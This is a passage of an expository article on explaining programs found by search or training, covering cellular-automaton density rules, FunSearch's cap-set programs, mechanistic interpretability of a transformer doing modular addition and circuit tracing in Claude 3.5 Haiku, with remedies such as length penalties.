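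The striped rule works in a similar way, but its boundaries move at different speeds. One crosses the black block at one cell per step, while another crosses the white block at half a cell per step. In one test, the row settled into 85 black cells and 64 white ones. The boundary crossing the black block still finished first, so the row wrongly turned white. The checkerboard rule classified the same row correctly.

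Only nine of the 300 evolutionary runs produced rules that work by such collisions. In 11 runs, the best rules almost always gave the same answer. The other 280 produced rules that turn the row one colour unless it contains a large enough block of the other colour, which then spreads. One such rule turns the row black unless it contains a block of eight white cells. A longer row is more likely to contain such a block by chance, whatever its majority, so the rule's accuracy falls from 65.6 per cent on 149 cells to 50.4 per cent on 999.

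### Testing the explanation

A convincing explanation can be wrong, so Crutchfield and colleagues tested the role of the checkerboard by removing it. They took several ancestors of the checkerboard rule and changed the two table entries that keep a checkerboard going. This made no difference to accuracy in an ancestor from generation 8, but in one from generation 17, accuracy fell from 59.5 to 54 per cent. The pattern had appeared before it was useful, and later rules came to depend on it.

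Hordijk, Crutchfield and Mitchell (1998), in *Mechanisms of Emergent Computation in Cellular Automata*, used a stricter test, predicting a rule's accuracy from its boundaries alone. They measured which boundaries remain once the initial disorder has settled. They then placed boundaries at random with the same frequencies, moved them at their known speeds and looked up the result of each collision. From that point on, the simulation did not use the rule table. The results for five rules from one evolutionary run, in order of appearance, were:

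| Rule | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 52.9% | 51.5% |
| 3 | 54.1% | 54.9% |
| 4 | 74.5% | 69.2% |
| 5 | 76.9% | 77.0% |

The method also worked fairly well on a second task, in which all cells have to end up flashing in step. The best rule succeeded on every row tested, while the method predicted success on 96 per cent. Hordijk and colleagues trace part of this error to a zigzag pattern that repeats every four cells. The pattern cannot fill a ring of 149 cells, because 149 is not divisible by 4, but their simplified model allowed it to and counted those outcomes as failures.

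These are predictions of average accuracy, so they do not show how well the method would identify which rows a rule gets wrong.

### A symmetry in FunSearch's code

Reading a found program can also improve the next search. Romera-Paredes and colleagues wanted to raise the lower bound on the growth of cap sets, so they used FunSearch to look for admissible sets, which describe how to combine small cap sets into large ones. One program produced a set of points with 12 coordinates, which raised the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184.

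The researchers read the code and noticed that it treated the coordinates in four groups of three. They checked the set and found that rotating the three values within any group left the whole set unchanged. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), they recall guessing that larger sets with this symmetry would exist, and they changed the input so that FunSearch looked only for those.

The restriction makes the space much smaller. Four groups of three give 3^4 = 81 combinations of rotations, so deciding about one point can decide up to 81 at once. The new searches raised the bound to 2.2195 and then 2.2202. A program of only a few lines generates the last set, which has 237,984 points.

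In the talk *FunSearch*, Fawzi (2026), one of the researchers, shows a raw list of points beside a program that produces them and argues that programs can be more insightful. This is convincing here because few people would spot the symmetry in a long list of points. But mathematicians still had to recognise that the symmetry was useful, and the code doesn't explain why symmetric sets can be so large.

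Romera-Paredes and colleagues attribute the readability of FunSearch's programs to the language model's training on code written by people, and to FunSearch's bias toward short programs, which leads to symmetric solutions because they take less code to describe.

### How a small network adds

Researchers have also recovered algorithms from the weights of neural networks. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind language models. It learned to add two numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7.

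The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. It took about 10,000 passes through the data to get nearly all the others right too. Its accuracy on the training pairs was therefore the same whether it had only memorised them or had learned to add.

The trained weights turn each number into a position on a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. Each possible answer c to a + b then gets a score of

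cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which equals 1 when c is correct. The network mainly uses five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One value would leave the answer hard to pick out. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 scores about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by intervening in the network. Performance fell to chance when they removed the five key frequencies, but improved slightly when they removed the other 95 per cent. Replacing the network's outputs with the formula lowered the loss on pairs the network had not trained on. When they applied the same interventions during training, they found that the mechanism formed gradually before accuracy on new pairs jumped.

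Later work changed how researchers describe the mechanism. According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that some networks add the angles (a "clock"), while others add the coordinates of the two points (a "pizza"). *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 identify any number from 0 to 14. In one pizza network that adds modulo 59, a group of units favours answers about 3.93 apart. Several groups with different spacings together single out one answer.

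*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also reports periodic features in an image-generating network trained on the same kind of task. The 2023 account seems right for the network it describes, but that mechanism may be one version of something more general. Removing parts of a network shows whether they matter, but not which description of them is most useful.

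### Explanations of large language models

Large models are much harder to explain. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, March 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku produces particular answers. The researchers replaced parts of the model with a more readable approximation, traced which internal features led to an answer, and changed those features in the original model to check the trace.

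For example, the model has to work out that Dallas is in Texas before it can name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers found features that represent Texas. When they replaced these with features for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. For the sum 36 + 59, they found one path that estimates the size of the result and another that works out its last digit. When they prompted the model to explain how it had added the numbers, its output described carrying the 1, the method children learn at school.

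The researchers said that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a small part of the mechanism. The prompts were not a random sample of what people ask, so this doesn't mean that they explained a quarter of the model's behaviour. A successful intervention shows only that a feature matters for the prompts tested, and the model might answer a differently worded question by a different mechanism.

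### What the two sides have shown

In Wolfram's experiments, random mutation often found solutions with no mechanism that he could see. He extrapolates that most such systems have no higher-level explanation. He expects the processes inside them to be irreducible but doesn't prove it. Failing to see a mechanism is weak evidence that none exists, because the density rules also look meaningless as tables, and researchers found their mechanism only when they chose a different level of description.

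The successful explanations are also a selected sample, since density classification and modular addition have simple mathematical goals and people already knew good ways to do both. Part of the difference may come from the task. A pattern that must last for 50 steps only has to work from one starting row, while a density rule has to work on random rows that change in every generation. A mechanism that works on many inputs is more likely to be regular, and so easier to describe. This is plausible but untested, and even if true, it would not guarantee a short explanation for a task as varied as writing English.

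Wolfram's loophole allows for all these cases. The fifth rule in Hordijk and colleagues' table settles into clear boundaries after about 12 steps on average, and a closely related rule takes 81 steps to finish. If the boundaries determine the outcome, a person could often work it out around step 12 without running the remaining steps. That shortcut is a pocket of reducibility, and it gives people exactly what they want to know. It is still an open question how much of a large model's behaviour lies in such pockets.

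A partial explanation of a program can help people predict some of its failures. Once they know that a rule looks for eight adjacent white cells, they can construct a mostly black row that it will misclassify. But a partial explanation can't rule out other failures. For modular addition, researchers could check the network on all 12,769 pairs. Nobody can check a language model on every prompt, and a rare failure may depend on the unexplained part.

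### Making found programs easier to read

A search tends to add parts that make a program harder to read. In the runs Pelleriti and colleagues studied on mathematical problems, the best program was typically 1.33 times as long as the starting program and had 1.70 times as many numerical constants. On programming contest problems, where the starting programs were already large, neither the length nor the number of constants changed much.

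**Penalising length** is the most direct remedy. Suppose one program is 90 per cent accurate and has 100 lines, and another is 85 per cent accurate and has 20. If the search subtracts 0.1 percentage points for each line, the programs score 80 and 83, so it selects the shorter one even though it is five points less accurate. If the search subtracts 0.05 points for each line, they score 85 and 84, so it selects the longer one.

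FunSearch avoids trading score directly against length by comparing lengths only among programs with identical scores on every input. It groups these programs together and favours the shorter ones when it chooses examples for the next prompt. Short programs are not always readable, though, as Wolfram's minimal arrays show. A preference for short programs removes unnecessary code, but if it is too strong, it also favours the tricks that make compact programs hard to understand.

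A penalty can even improve the result. Nanda and colleagues trained their network with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the network's weights. Weight decay removed the memorised answers after the general mechanism had formed, and without any such penalty the network did not learn to add new pairs of numbers.

After the search has finished, a person can **remove unused parts** by deleting one part at a time, running the evaluator again, and leaving out whatever doesn't affect the score. This can remove a part that matters only for inputs the evaluator doesn't use. For example, the eight unused entries behind Wolfram's 51-step pattern are unused only when the pattern starts from a single red cell. Reading the program isn't a reliable way to identify unused parts either, because some may look unconnected but still affect the result, as some cells in Thompson's circuit did.

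People have to choose a **readable program space** before the search starts. FunSearch's skeleton left only one short function to explain, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that the skeleton generally improved results. For Wolfram's rule 30, the readable array computes the same function as the smallest one, so it is larger but just as accurate. On harder tasks, the readable space may not contain the best program. People can estimate how much performance they lose by running the same search in a less restricted space and comparing the scores on hidden tests.
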